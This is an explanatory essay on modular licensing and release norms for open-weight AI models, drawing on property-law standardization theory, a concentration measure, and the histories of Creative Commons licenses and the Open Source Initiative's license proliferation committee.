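# Modular licenses and the norms for releasing powerful AI models

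## What a modular license is and how to tell whether norms converge

A license is a legal text that states what other people may do with an owner's work and on what conditions. A modular license consists of standard clauses that the owner can add or leave out without rewriting the rest. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known licenses for text, photographs and music, offers four options that combine into six licenses. Some AI developers now license the models they publish in a similar way, mostly to forbid uses such as surveillance or weapons. Standard clauses could lead developers to adopt common terms, but they could also increase the number of different terms in use. The outcome matters for AI because a developer who publishes a model has few other ways to influence what people do with it.

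### What a release gives away

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it generates its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the license allows people to do with them. Many people call these models "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

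Suppose a lab with six staff downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on hospital discharge notes so that it summarizes them well. The lab can then keep the new weights on its own servers and let hospitals send text to the model, or it can upload the weights to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor usage, impose rate limits, spot anomalous activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore draws its critical boundary at the point where weights become public.

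A lab cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can delete the file from Hugging Face, but anyone who has stored or rehosted the model still has it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer cannot make users adopt a fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI found a hazard in that model, it could not patch or withdraw every copy, as a company can with a closed model. A company that keeps a model closed can always release its weights later.

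A few safeguards remain after a lab releases a model for download. Safety training stays in the weights, though Tse and colleagues report that attackers can often undo it with a few steps of further training. The lab can embed a watermark that helps trace copies, but a determined person can remove it. Hosting sites can check who downloads what. The license also remains, but it blocks nothing by itself. It gives the lab grounds for a complaint or a lawsuit, and it gives a company's lawyers a reason to turn a project down. Someone who means harm will ignore it, and the lab will rarely find out. So a license probably has most effect on hospitals, firms and universities, which have something to lose.

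### The parts of a license

A license clause can permit, require or forbid something. Suppose the lab picks a permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The license permits a software company to copy, alter and sell the model, requires it to keep the notices that came with the model, and doesn't forbid any use.

The lab may want further conditions. A copyleft or share-alike condition would require the company to put any modified version it shares under the same license or a compatible one. A commercial-threshold clause would impose extra duties on users above a set size, measured in revenue or monthly users. For example, the company would need a separate agreement with the lab once it passed ten million monthly users. A use restriction, or behavioral-use clause, forbids particular uses. Our lab knows what discharge notes contain, so it wants to stop insurers from using its model to deny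 coverage.

A company under this kind of ban may pass the model to somebody who has never seen the ban. Licenses usually address this with a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the work or a derivative to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) add both use restrictions and a flow-down clause to models, code or applications, and a RAIL generator lets developers pick restrictions from a menu.

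Any of these clauses can be a license module, meaning a standard clause or option that a licensor can add or leave out without rewriting the rest. The insurance ban is a module if the lab ticks a box for it in a license generator, and a custom clause if the founder writes it herself. A module usually has a license steward, a body that writes the text, issues new versions and retires old ones. A founder who writes her own clause is its steward, and she will probably never issue a second version.

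Later the lab wants to merge its model with another one. Two licenses are compatible if one work can combine material under both without violating either. If the other model has a share-alike license that allows no added restrictions, the lab has to drop either the insurance ban or the merger. Such conflicts become more common as the number of licenses grows. This growth is called license proliferation when it makes licenses hard to choose, understand or combine.

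### Why standard parts might help

The best argument for standard parts comes from property law. People may write almost any contract they like, but modern legal systems recognize only a few forms of ownership. Merrill and Smith (2000), in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, attribute this difference to the burden that unusual forms of ownership place on strangers.

In their example, a hundred people own watches. One of them, A, sells a friend the right to use his watch on Mondays, as a property right that also binds later buyers. People learn that someone has sold a Monday right, but not who. Anyone buying a watch must now check that it includes the right to use it on Mondays. Suppose the sale is worth $10 to A and adds $1 of checking costs for each of the hundred owners. A gains $9 after his own checking costs, but the group bears $100 in costs for a $10 benefit, so it is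 $90 worse off. A has no reason to take the other owners' costs into account. With n owners, a private gain g and a cost c to each owner, A goes ahead whenever g > c, whereas the group benefits only if g > nc.

A similar argument applies to models. If the founder writes a new kind of clause, a few customers may walk away, and she will notice that, but she won't notice that a compliance officer at an unrelated company now has to look for such clauses in every model license. The analogy is imperfect, because a license is closer to a contract than to ownership. But the license travels with the model to people the lab has never dealt with, and the watch argument depends on that feature. Smith (2006), in *Modularity in Contracts*, places boilerplate, the standard language that recurs from one contract to the next, somewhere between contract and property for a similar reason. Fairfield, in *The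 Cost of Consent*, extends the argument to contract law generally and treats consent itself as an information cost that standardization can reduce.

A single license for everyone would keep reading costs low, but it would create what Merrill and Smith call frustration costs, the losses people suffer when the available forms do not let them do what they want. The best number of forms is the point at which one more would add as much in reading costs as it saves in frustration costs. This leaves room for some variety, and building blocks allow more. Courts have disagreed, for example, about what a lease "for the duration of the war" is. A tenant who wants one can instead sign a ten-year lease that ends early if the war ends, which does the same job with familiar parts, and a lawyer can tell at once when it expires. Modules likewise let a lab get an unusual combination of terms while the reader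 recognizes every piece.

Merrill and Smith argue that once land registers made property rights easier to look up, the law could allow more kinds of them. License labels that software can read might similarly make more kinds of model license workable.

Smith also has some evidence that contracts take more effort to read than to write. He looked at 220 governing-law clauses, which settle whose law applies to a contract, in a sample of American business agreements, and 215 of them named a single jurisdiction. Splitting the issues between two states takes only a couple of extra lines, but Smith argues that drafters rarely do it because every later reader would have to work out how the tailored clause interacts with the rest of the contract.

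*Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) adds that standards grow once they have a start because common terms bring two kinds of benefit. Learning benefits come from past use, which has exposed drafting errors, produced court rulings on the wording, and shown investors what it means. Network benefits come from future use, since a firm whose clause stays common can count on lawyers who know it and on new rulings that clear up doubts. Both kinds flow from earlier users to later ones, but only network benefits also flow back. If the lab chooses Apache 2.0, most of its customers' lawyers will have read the license before and will keep encountering it.

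The text that becomes standard may not be a good one. Kahan and Klausner describe how a clause can stay standard after it becomes obsolete, how a poor clause can become standard from the start, and how everybody can end up using one clause when some would do better with another. Lawyers also have a reason to prefer standard clauses, because a standard clause that goes wrong harms their reputation less than one they wrote themselves. Kahan and Klausner's later paper, *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (1997), examined event-risk covenants, which protect bondholders against events such as takeovers. It found moderate to strong support for the presence of learning or network effects, together with switching costs. It also found that the banks underwriting the bonds significantly influenced which terms firms chose. A hosting site that offers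 uploaders a ready-made list of licenses could have a similar influence.

### Why they might not

The objection to modules is that they allow too many different licenses. Each independent yes-or-no module doubles the number of possible licenses, so k modules allow 2^k of them. Four modules allow 16 licenses, and fifteen allow 32,768. A short menu can therefore produce thousands of distinct licenses, and most pairs of them will differ in at least one clause that matters for compatibility.

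Defenders of modular licenses can reasonably reply that nobody needs to read all 32,768 licenses. A reader who knows the fifteen modules can read any combination of them, so the effort grows with k rather than 2^k. This is true only if the modules are independent. If one clause changes the meaning of another, the reader has to learn the interactions too. Fifteen modules form 105 pairs, and groups of three or more may also interact.

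Contract lawyers have reasons to doubt that clauses are independent. *Modularity is not the Law* (2015) lists ordinary boilerplate that affects a whole contract without any visible cross-reference, such as integration clauses, which make the written text the complete agreement, and waiver clauses. It adds that drafters can opt out of at least some of the legal rules that cause this. Smith points to another such rule in modern contract law, under which a serious breach by one side can excuse the other from performing, so that duties in separate parts of the contract depend on each other. *The Architecture of Contract Innovation* mapped the structure of merger agreements and found them integrated to a material extent, and so less modular than the theory would suggest. Merrill, in *Property as Modularity*, later called the modularity model an advance on the simpler standardization theory he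 had developed with Smith, though he accepted it with reservations.

The clauses in the lab's license interact. An insurance ban without a flow-down clause may bind only the first person to download the model. With a flow-down clause, the ban also applies to every later version. If the license adds share-alike, other developers who want to reuse the work must accept the ban or not use it. The lab has in effect made one choice, though a checkbox menu presents it as three.

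The 2^k count also does not show which licenses developers use. Thousands of combinations may go unused while nearly everyone picks the same two. Checking whether that has happened requires a measure of how concentrated developers' choices are.

### Norms and three measures of convergence

A release norm is a shared expectation about the terms on which developers release a model, so a common practice is not always a norm. If most small labs choose Apache 2.0 because it sits at the top of a list, and nobody would remark on a lab that chose otherwise, the choice is a habit and not yet a norm. If customers ask a lab why its medical model lacks an insurance ban, there is a norm, even if half the labs break it. Expectations are hard to observe, so most of the available evidence concerns behavior. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* similarly relies on behavior when it describes the traditional terms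 that well-advised firms keep using, even where tailored terms would suit them better, as "contracting norms of a sort".

Three kinds of behavior count as evidence, and they can point in different directions:

- Convergence of texts: developers use the same license documents.
- Convergence of clauses: developers adopt the same restrictions, in whatever documents they appear.
- Survival of terms: the restrictions are still attached after other people have modified and re-uploaded the model.

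Ten labs could write ten different licenses that all contain the insurance ban, in which case the clause converges but the texts do not. They could also adopt one license with a blank schedule for forbidden uses and each fill it in differently. Even a ban that every lab adopts may disappear downstream because, according to Tse and colleagues, use restrictions do not reliably carry over to the derivatives that people upload to hosting platforms. If four out of five re-uploaders kept the ban at each step, only about half of the copies three steps from the original would still carry it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

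For texts, the obvious measure is the length of the list of licenses in use, and it misleads badly. A better one comes from political science, where Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, faced the same problem with parliaments full of tiny parties. Take each license's share of all models, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

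Squaring shrinks small shares far more than large ones, so rare licenses barely count. If all licenses have equal shares, N is simply their number. Some invented markets show how far the two counts can part:

| Licenses in use | Shares of models | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% each | 20 |
| 20 | one at 81%, nineteen at 1% each | 1.5 |
| 12 | two at 45%, ten at 1% each | 2.5 |
| 5 | 20% each | 5 |

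The second market has four times as many licenses as the last but is much less fragmented. Licenses can proliferate, in the sense that many exist, even when almost everyone uses the same one.

The same formula works for clauses if licenses with identical restrictions count as one group. Suppose that in the last market four of the five licenses contain the insurance ban and no other restriction, and the fifth restricts nothing. The groups then have shares of 80% and 20%, and the effective number falls from 5 to about 1.5, because the labs use different licenses but most of them impose the same restriction. The formula doesn't measure compatibility, though. Two licenses with equal shares give N = 2 whether developers can mix them freely or not at all.

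Much also depends on what one counts. If 90 of 100 models carry Apache 2.0 and the other ten each carry a different custom license, the effective number of licenses counted by models is 1.2, and norms seem to have converged. But if those ten are the strongest models and each has 8% of all downloads, while the other 90 share the remaining 20%, the effective number counted by downloads is 9.6.

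## Creative Commons: four options, six licenses

Creative Commons released its first licenses in December 2002. It has since withdrawn several of them, revised the rest four times and tried to measure how people use them, so its history is a long test of whether a menu of standard clauses leads people to adopt common terms.

Copyright covers a photograph from the moment somebody takes it, and anyone who wants to reuse it beyond the law's exceptions must ask the owner. *Exploring Creative Commons* (Elkin-Koren, 2006) gives the example of a schoolteacher who wants to hand out poems in class. The poets would probably agree for free, but finding them and getting permission takes more effort than one lesson is worth, so she may give up. With a Creative Commons license, the owner gives everyone permission in advance.

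An author picks from four options on a web page:

- Attribution (BY): reusers must credit the author.
- Noncommercial (NC): people may reuse the work only for noncommercial purposes.
- No derivatives (ND): people may share exact copies but not adaptations.
- Share-alike (SA): anyone who shares an adaptation must put it under the same license.

The website then supplies the matching license in three layers: a full legal text, a short summary in plain language, and a description that software can read. Search engines can use that description to find, for example, photographs that allow adaptation.

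### From sixteen combinations to six licenses

The four options make 16 combinations. Share-alike sets a condition on adaptations and no derivatives forbids them, so a license can't sensibly contain both. This rules out four combinations, because attribution and noncommercial can each be on or off alongside that pair. Another combination contains no options, and Creative Commons had a separate public domain dedication for authors who wanted to impose no conditions. That leaves eleven licenses.

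Creative Commons' records match this count. *Announcing (and explaining) our new 2.0 licenses* (2004) describes a cut from "eleven possible to six". Creative Commons' online list of retired licenses gives the same date, 25 May 2004, for five licenses that don't require attribution: NoDerivs, NoDerivs-NonCommercial, NonCommercial, NonCommercial-ShareAlike and ShareAlike.

Creative Commons made attribution standard because 97–98% of licensors chose it. It promised to consider restoring the option if there was a "huge uprising", and it let authors who didn't want credit waive it. Making attribution optional had nearly doubled the number of licenses but added almost no variety in what licensors chose. By Laakso and Taagepera's formula, two groups with shares of 98% and 2% have an effective number of 1.04. With attribution fixed, the other three options give eight combinations. Two of these combine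 ShareAlike with NoDerivatives, which conflict, so six licenses remain: BY, BY-SA, BY-NC, BY-ND, BY-NC-SA and BY-NC-ND.

### How the steward kept the menu short

The cut to six did not end the experiments. According to Creative Commons' *Celebrating Freesound 2.0, retiring Sampling+ licenses* (2011), the organization knew that "license proliferation" had a bad name among software developers, but the world outside software seemed varied enough to justify licenses for particular niches. It considered a license for education, which it never issued. It did issue a license that granted broad permissions only in developing countries, and several for musicians who wanted others to sample their work. It later retired all of these:

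| Date retired | License | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Five licenses without attribution | Low demand |
| June 2007 | Developing Nations | Did not allow noncommercial sharing worldwide; low demand |
| June 2007 | Sampling | Did not allow noncommercial sharing of the whole work; low demand |
| October 2010 | Public Domain Dedication and Certification | Specific to the US; mixed two different purposes |
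| September 2011 | Sampling+ | Incompatible with every other Creative Commons license; low demand |
| September 2011 | NonCommercial Sampling+ | Low demand |

CC0 and the Public Domain Mark replaced the 2010 entry. Owners use CC0 to waive their rights, and the Public Domain Mark labels works that are already free of copyright.

Creative Commons' *Retiring standalone DevNations and one Sampling license* (2007) estimates that the two licenses withdrawn that June each had 0.01% of total use, or between about 5,000 and 14,000 works by the organization's own yearly totals. Low demand was only part of the reason for withdrawing them. The Developing Nations license opened a work only to readers in poor countries, which fell short of the standards of the open access movement in scientific publishing. The Sampling license let people remix a song but not share the song itself. Creative Commons also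 announced that it would adopt no license that failed to allow at least noncommercial sharing, unless it had first held a substantial public discussion.

It also suggested that Creative Commons could keep the Developing Nations terms as an option for licensors to add to five of the other licenses, which would have brought the number of choices back to eleven. Creative Commons still offers the same six licenses and two public domain tools, so the option was never adopted.

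Sampling+ lasted longer, despite an early warning sign. The license allowed commercial remixes but only noncommercial sharing of the original. When staff tried to describe these terms in a form software could read, the existing vocabulary did not fit. "Prohibits commercial use" was too broad, because commercial remixes were allowed, so they had to invent a new permission, "Sharing", defined as noncommercial distribution. Creative Commons later concluded that writing such descriptions is a useful check when drafting a license. The check takes little work, and any steward of a modular system could use it. If a new clause needs new vocabulary, it probably won't combine well with the old ones.

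Retiring a license affects only new works. A song released under Sampling+ in 2008 still carries that license, and Creative Commons keeps the old links working. A steward can therefore stop a bad license from spreading but cannot replace it on works that already have it.

Creative Commons also controls its name through a trademark policy, which bars people from calling a work CC-licensed if they have added restrictions to the permissions in the license. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) links this rule to standardization, since readers who see the name should be able to rely on the terms without checking for extra ones. Authors can still write a custom license, but they have to call it something else.

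The licenses also varied by country. By 2009 volunteers had translated them and adapted them to the law of 52 jurisdictions. If each jurisdiction had all six licenses, there were 312 national texts, not counting older versions. These variants were a serious problem for share-alike under version 1.0, because an adaptation had to carry exactly the same license as the original. Version 2.0 also let an adaptation carry a later version of that license, or a national version with the same options. After much argument, Creative Commons kept BY-SA and BY-NC-SA separate, so nobody can republish a mix of material under the two licenses.

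Creative Commons dates version 2.5 to 2005 and version 3.0 to 2007. Version 4.0 was released in 2013 as a single international text, with official translations instead of the national adaptations of earlier versions. It had seven official translations by 2015 and gained seven more in 2017. The national system had convergence of clauses without convergence of texts. For example, a Japanese BY-SA and a Spanish BY-SA imposed the same main conditions in different documents. Version 4.0 made the texts converge too, at least for new works.

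### Which licenses people chose

There is no registry of licensed works, so Creative Commons estimated its totals from the number of web pages linking to each license and from the counts of platforms such as the photo site Flickr. Creative Commons' *Metrics/License statistics* calls this "a very inexact science". For the end of 2006, Creative Commons' *Notes on CC adoption metrics from The Power of Open* gives 51 million works, while the later annual reports give 140 million. In a comment on Creative Commons' *Measuring the size and state of the commons*, a researcher who had checked German blogs by hand wrote that only 70% of the pages selected by such links were actually under a Creative Commons license.

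The counts still show a clear trend. Creative Commons calls a license "free culture" if it allows both commercial use and adaptation, which covers BY, BY-SA and the public domain tools. The figures below come from the *Notes* up to 2010, and then from Creative Commons' *State of the Commons* (2014) and the editions for 2015 and 2016:

| Year | Works | Share allowing both commercial use and adaptation |
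|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.9 million | 22% |
| 2006 | 51 million | 24% |
| 2008 | 215 million | 32% |
| 2010 | 408 million | 39% |
| 2014 | 882 million | 56% |
| 2015 | 1.1 billion | 64% |
| 2016 | 1.2 billion | 65% |

Some of the jump between 2010 and 2014 may come from a switch from Yahoo's search data to Google's. The total reached 1.4 billion in the 2017 edition and nearly 2 billion in Creative Commons' *Annual Report 2019*. Creative Commons' *Celebrating 25 Years of Choosing to Share* (2026) refers to "tens of billions of works". These later totals do not include a breakdown by license.

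For three years the shares of the individual licenses are available:

| License | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BY | 19% | 24% | 20% |
| BY-SA | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| BY-ND | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| BY-NC | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| BY-NC-SA | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| BY-NC-ND | 22% | 14% | 14% |
| Public domain tools | 4% | 3% | 8% |

With the public domain tools counted as one group, the effective number of licenses was 4.5 in 2014, 4.2 in 2015 and 4.5 in 2016. So people agreed on a set of licenses to choose from without settling on one. BY-ND was almost unused, but no license had a majority. The share of licenses containing the noncommercial option fell the most, from about two-thirds in 2009 to a third in 2016.

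The education writer Stephen Downes doubted that the rise of free licenses reflected what people wanted. Flickr supplied 356 million of the 391 million images in the 2015 count, and almost three-quarters of its licensed photos had non-free licenses. On the art site DeviantArt, non-free licenses outnumbered free ones ten to one. The free works came largely from sites that offer a single Creative Commons license, such as Wikipedia, which uses BY-SA, and YouTube, where users who pick Creative Commons get BY. Downes also found odd entries in the data, which listed 140 million works for Wikipedia, though it had 35.9 million articles, and 133 million for the music site Libre.fm, a figure that was actually its number of song plays.

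If these two corrections are right, the free share in 2015 falls from 64% to about 54%, which is still a slim majority and close to the 2014 figure. His point about platforms matters more. Most people who had a choice kept some restriction, and the average moved because sites with one fixed license grew. Creative Commons' own explanation is similar. It attributed the increase partly to a growing diversity in where people use its licenses. Content platforms seem to have played the same part here as underwriters did in Kahan and Klausner's bond study. A platform that fixes the license can quickly produce convergence on its own site, whatever its users would have picked.

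### Whether "noncommercial" means the same to both sides

A module saves effort only if the person who picks it and the person who reads it understand it the same way. The noncommercial option was an obvious one to check for this. It bars uses "primarily intended for or directed toward commercial advantage or private monetary compensation", and people on Creative Commons mailing lists kept asking whether that covered a blog with advertisements or a school that charged for photocopies. The organization had collected almost a hundred such cases.

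In 2008, with money from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, Creative Commons commissioned the market research firm Netpop Research to study the meaning of "noncommercial". Creative Commons' *Defining "Noncommercial"* (2009) describes interviews with more than 20 experts and focus groups with over 90 people. Nearly all the focus group participants agreed that the distinction between commercial and noncommercial use was important, but none could offer a definition that satisfied the rest of their group.

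The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American internet users who had created content in the past year and 1,005 who had used other people's. Respondents gave their own definitions and rated uses from 1 (definitely noncommercial) to 100 (definitely commercial), first from general descriptions and then from detailed cases. They also read the wording of the license. Separate polls, open to anyone who followed Creative Commons, drew 3,337 creators and 437 users from around the world.

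The samples have limits. The American respondents came from a panel of volunteers rewarded for answering surveys, and only 5–6% of those invited responded. Respondents to the open polls selected themselves. Creative Commons warns against comparing the two groups directly.

Creative Commons' *Defining Noncommercial report published* (2009) reports that 87% of creators and 85% of users found the license's definition of noncommercial use the same as or compatible with their own, while 7% of creators and 11% of users called it incompatible. About three-quarters of each group assumed that other people shared their definition.

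The ratings of particular uses were less tidy:

| Use | Creators | Users | Creators, open poll | Users, open poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertising in general | 84.6 | 82.6 | – | – |
| Nonprofit's site where ads cover its costs | 59.2 | 71.7 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| Use that makes money, in general | 89.4 | 91.7 | – | – |
| Personal or private use | 24.3 | 16.0 | 8.2 | 7.8 |

Creators' and users' ratings differ by two points for advertising in general, but by more than twelve when a nonprofit runs ads to pay for its hosting. The open-poll respondents, who knew the licenses best, put this use on the noncommercial side of the scale. People approved of the definition partly because they read their own views into it. The study suggests they did this with advertising, which most respondents considered commercial although the license text does not mention it.

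The disagreement does little damage, because users generally rated the borderline cases as more commercial than creators did. A cautious user therefore tends to avoid uses that the creator would have allowed. Creators who earned money from their work, who have the most reason to sue, were also more lenient than other creators. Creative Commons knew of few disputes over the term. It advised users in doubt to find another work or ask the owner.

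That advice works against the purpose of the licenses, which is to spare people from asking. About half of the open-poll respondents who had released works under a noncommercial license had received a request for specific permission. Some of those requests were surely for plainly commercial uses, which would have needed permission anyway. The rest suggest that the noncommercial module only partly removed the need to ask.

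Creative Commons had considered splitting the noncommercial option into several kinds, such as one that dealt with advertising. The study gave it reason not to, because people stopped agreeing about advertising as soon as the researchers added details, and each new kind of clause would have needed its own boundary. The study also made the organization wary of rewording the existing clause, since licensors had already relied on it. An AI license that forbids "surveillance" would probably have the same problem, since nearly everyone can accept the word and still disagree about whether it covers a shop that uses a model to search its security footage.

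### The dispute over a common standard

Elkin-Koren shares the goal of making works easier to reuse but thinks that offering a menu of licenses undermines it. She compares Creative Commons with the GNU General Public License (GPL), the main copyleft license for software, which commits everyone who uses it to one idea of freedom. Creative Commons, by contrast, treats any license short of full copyright as a contribution to sharing. She argues that without even a minimal common standard, the licenses share only the principle that authors should control their own works.

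She expects two harms from this. Readers have to work out their rights and duties for each work, so a growing variety of terms replaces the old uncertainty with a new one. She worries more about the effect on authors. Many people used to post writing and pictures online without conditions, on the unspoken understanding that others could reuse them noncommercially. A convenient licensing tool encourages them to think of an email or a snapshot as property and to set limits on its use, which extends copyright further into daily life.

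*Creative Commons as Conversational Copyright* argues for choice. American copyright once required authors to take certain steps, and protection lasted for an initial term that owners could renew, though most did not. In 1976 Congress replaced this with automatic protection on nearly uniform terms. Authors differ in how much control they want, and a menu of licenses restores some of the choice that the law had removed. Merrill and Smith would call this benefit a reduction in frustration costs, whereas Elkin-Koren is concerned with reading costs.

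*Private Ordering of User Generated Content* (2009), a post on the research blog Governance Across Borders, agrees with her that open licensing offers too much choice. But it treats the success of private licensing as an empirical question, and points out that the GPL, itself a private license, became the de facto standard for free software.

The evidence since then supports parts of both positions. Creative Commons answered some of the criticism in 2007, when it adopted noncommercial sharing as the minimum for every license, a common standard but a weaker one than the GPL's. The licenses also stayed easy to understand, with only four options to learn. But authors' choices bear out Elkin-Koren's prediction that a menu would not lead them to a single idea of freedom. As late as 2016 a third of works still barred commercial use, although Creative Commons had been recommending since at least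 2009 that licensors consider dropping that restriction. Her argument about attitudes is harder to settle, since a count of licenses can't show how many of those authors would otherwise have posted their work with no conditions.

### CC Signals and the reuse of works by AI

AI training raised a question that the four options did not cover. A photographer may be happy for a student to adapt her pictures but not for a company to train an image generator on them. Creative Commons presented a response in June 2025 (*CC Signals*, 2025). Its *CC signals* describes the original design, in which the steward of a large collection, such as an archive, would attach criteria for AI developers to meet, in a form that both people and software could read. The criteria concerned what developers should give back, for instance by crediting their sources. The signals were for stewards who wanted to allow reuse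 on conditions, while those who wanted to refuse it could use the opt-outs in a technical standard for AI preferences, then in development.

The plan relied on shared norms, and the people Creative Commons consulted said this was too weak. By April 2026, Creative Commons had accepted their view that preferences without enforcement would not change how AI companies behave.

Creative Commons also considered revising the licenses and decided against it, for reasons that bear on any modular system. The licenses cover only copyright and related rights. In some countries, exceptions to copyright allow AI training without permission, so license conditions on it have no force there. A ban on AI training would add a restriction beyond copyright, a kind of restriction the licenses have always excluded. Licensors also disagree deeply about attempts to control AI use beyond copyright, which some regard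 as a betrayal of the open movement and others as essential. A fifth option could in principle have served both groups, but it would have doubled the number of licenses from six to twelve.

Meanwhile, some publishers are using the existing options as a defense. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) names the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research, among those that now recommend BY-NC-ND, the most restrictive of the six licenses. The organization considers this approach too broad, because the license also stops researchers from publishing translations or adapted figures. If many publishers follow, the long movement toward free licenses could reverse.

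The plans that Creative Commons published in May 2026 go beyond signals. Attribution, a preference in the first version, becomes a requirement. Creative Commons intends to show how AI systems can meet it when they look up documents to answer a question, because the source is known in that case. It has also proposed additions to the AI preferences standard so that opt-outs do not apply to uses such as preservation and nonprofit research. The most ambitious part is a legal tool for conditional access to whole collections. A library could set terms for companies that copy its holdings in bulk, while uses in the public interest would be exempt. Creative Commons scheduled a workshop in London that month to work on the design and planned to look for pilot users later in the year.

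## The Open Source Initiative and too many licenses

Creative Commons writes its own licenses, so it could decide to cut them from eleven to six. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that certifies software licenses as "open source", judges licenses written by others, so it had much less control over their number. In 2004, some of its constituents asked it to reduce that number.

OSI checks each submitted license against the Open Source Definition, a list of ten requirements. Some require a license to allow things such as free redistribution and derived works. Points 5 and 6, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists them, forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavor.

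These two points rule out use restrictions. The medical lab's ban on using its model to deny insurance coverage singles out a field of endeavor, so a license with that ban fails point 6. A commercial-threshold clause would probably fail point 5, because it treats large companies worse than everyone else. Creative Commons' noncommercial option would fail too. Copyleft passes because it imposes the same requirement on everyone and lets them use the software for any purpose.

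None of the licenses on OSI's list has use restrictions, because OSI rejects any license that does. Anyone can still write a license with such restrictions and publish software under it, and OSI can only object when they call it open source.

### How the list grew

In OSI's early years only a few licenses met the definition, among them the GPL, BSD, MIT and the Mozilla Public License (MPL). According to OSI's *The License Proliferation Project* (2006), the organization encouraged anyone who found these unsuitable to submit a new one. It received hundreds, discussed them all and approved about 60.

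Lawrence Rosen, who stepped down as OSI's general counsel in early 2005, gave a talk that week, reported by DevX, about the requests he had received. An applicant in Munich wanted a new license because he was dissatisfied with the US legal protections in an existing one. OSI knew only the law of its own jurisdiction and couldn't tell whether he was right. Lawyers at large companies would dislike a few parts of a license and propose a new one. Sun's proposed Common Development and Distribution License (CDDL) was so similar to the MPL that, according to Rosen, people wanted one better license instead of two.

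The OSI asked applicants to read the existing licenses before writing a new one. Few people will read 60 licenses closely, so many applicants guessed at what the existing ones lacked, and those who guessed wrong submitted duplicates. Each approved license added to the reading and made further duplicates more likely.

Sixty licenses also form 1,770 pairs, any of which may be incompatible. OSI acknowledged that code under many of its approved licenses could not legally be combined with code under others, which seriously limited what developers could build from existing code. In a LinuxWorld conference keynote quoted in Asay's *A call for license disarmament*, Martin Fink told any vendor planning a new license, "Stop, please don't."

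### A committee that could not remove licenses

OSI responded to the 2004 request by setting up a License Proliferation Committee. Its charter, which its chair posted to a mailing list in April 2005 (Majerus (2005), in *license proliferation committee charter*), limited the committee to advising OSI's board. The committee could never force a project to change its license, and it had to consult a license's steward before recommending anything about that license. No license would be "de-approved" in the sense of ceasing to count as open source.

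The committee therefore had to rely on persuasion. It could encourage stewards to mark their licenses as undesirable for new projects, as Intel had recently done. It could also publish comparisons, suggest that projects relicense, and sort the approved licenses into tiers according to whether people should use them in future.

The ban on de-approval makes sense because OSI's approval certified that a license met a definition, and low demand does not make that untrue. Creative Commons, by contrast, could withdraw its Sampling license partly because few people wanted it. If OSI had removed a license, existing projects that used it would also have been left with software that OSI no longer called open source, through no fault of their own.

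Officials at the Open Source Development Labs, an industry group, hoped OSI would go further by approving fewer new licenses and weeding out some old ones, according to ServerWatch's *OSI Tackles License ‘Explosion’*. On OSI's mailing list, one participant warned that nobody could easily take away a developer's freedom to draft a license. Bligh (2005), in *An explanation of the difficulty of solving licenseproliferation in one sentence*, replied that nobody was suggesting this. According to Bligh, people had at most proposed that OSI stop endorsing some licenses, and many wanted only a "secondary" category for licenses that met the definition but that OSI did not recommend.

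OSI could be stricter about new submissions. In 2005 it suggested three more guidelines: a new license must not duplicate an existing one, must be clear and simple, and must be reusable by people other than its author.

### The 2006 report

The committee first had to work out what people were complaining about. OSI's *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* (2006) distinguishes three meanings of "license proliferation":

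- Too many licenses make it hard for a developer to choose one. Individuals and small companies raised this most often.
- Some licenses don't work together, so nobody can combine the code they cover. This complaint came mostly from larger companies.
- A product built from many components may carry so many licenses that reading them all takes too long. This too came mostly from larger companies.

A list of recommended licenses would help a small company that can't decide which license to use. It would do less for compatibility, since Apache 2.0 and version 2 of the GPL, two popular licenses, conflict with each other. It would also do little at first for a company whose product contains many old components, because those components would keep their existing licenses.

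The committee had started to sort licenses into "recommended", "non-recommended" and "other". It abandoned this, and its members gave different reasons. In the July 2006 draft, which OSI (2006) reproduced in its board minutes, the committee argued that no single license serves everyone equally well. The licenses it would have recommended were also the ones already widely used or with a large following. It conceded that telling everybody to use the GPL would have solved the problem, but said this was not realistic. In the final version, it added that any such ranking was up to the board.

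John Cowan, a committee member, was blunter in a 2012 mailing list exchange. He recalled that the committee was supposed to sort licenses into best, okay and bad, but that "no one except me was willing to actually say that a license was bad". The explanations are compatible, since it's awkward to call a license bad when the charter requires consulting its steward first.

The committee settled on categories that describe licenses without ranking them:

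| Category | Licenses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, widely used or with strong communities | 9 | MIT |
| Special purpose | 3 | NASA's license, for US federal agencies |
| Redundant with more popular licenses | 9 | Fair License (redundant with BSD) |
| Non-reusable | 24 | Apple Public Source License |
| Other or miscellaneous | 5 | Artistic License |
| Superseded by a newer version | 4 | MPL 1.0 |
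| Voluntarily retired | 4 | Intel Open Source License |

These add up to 58 licenses. The committee placed 41 of them (71%) in the redundant, non-reusable, superseded or retired groups. It called many of the non-reusable ones vanity licenses, meaning they were written for one company's software and were of no use to anyone else.

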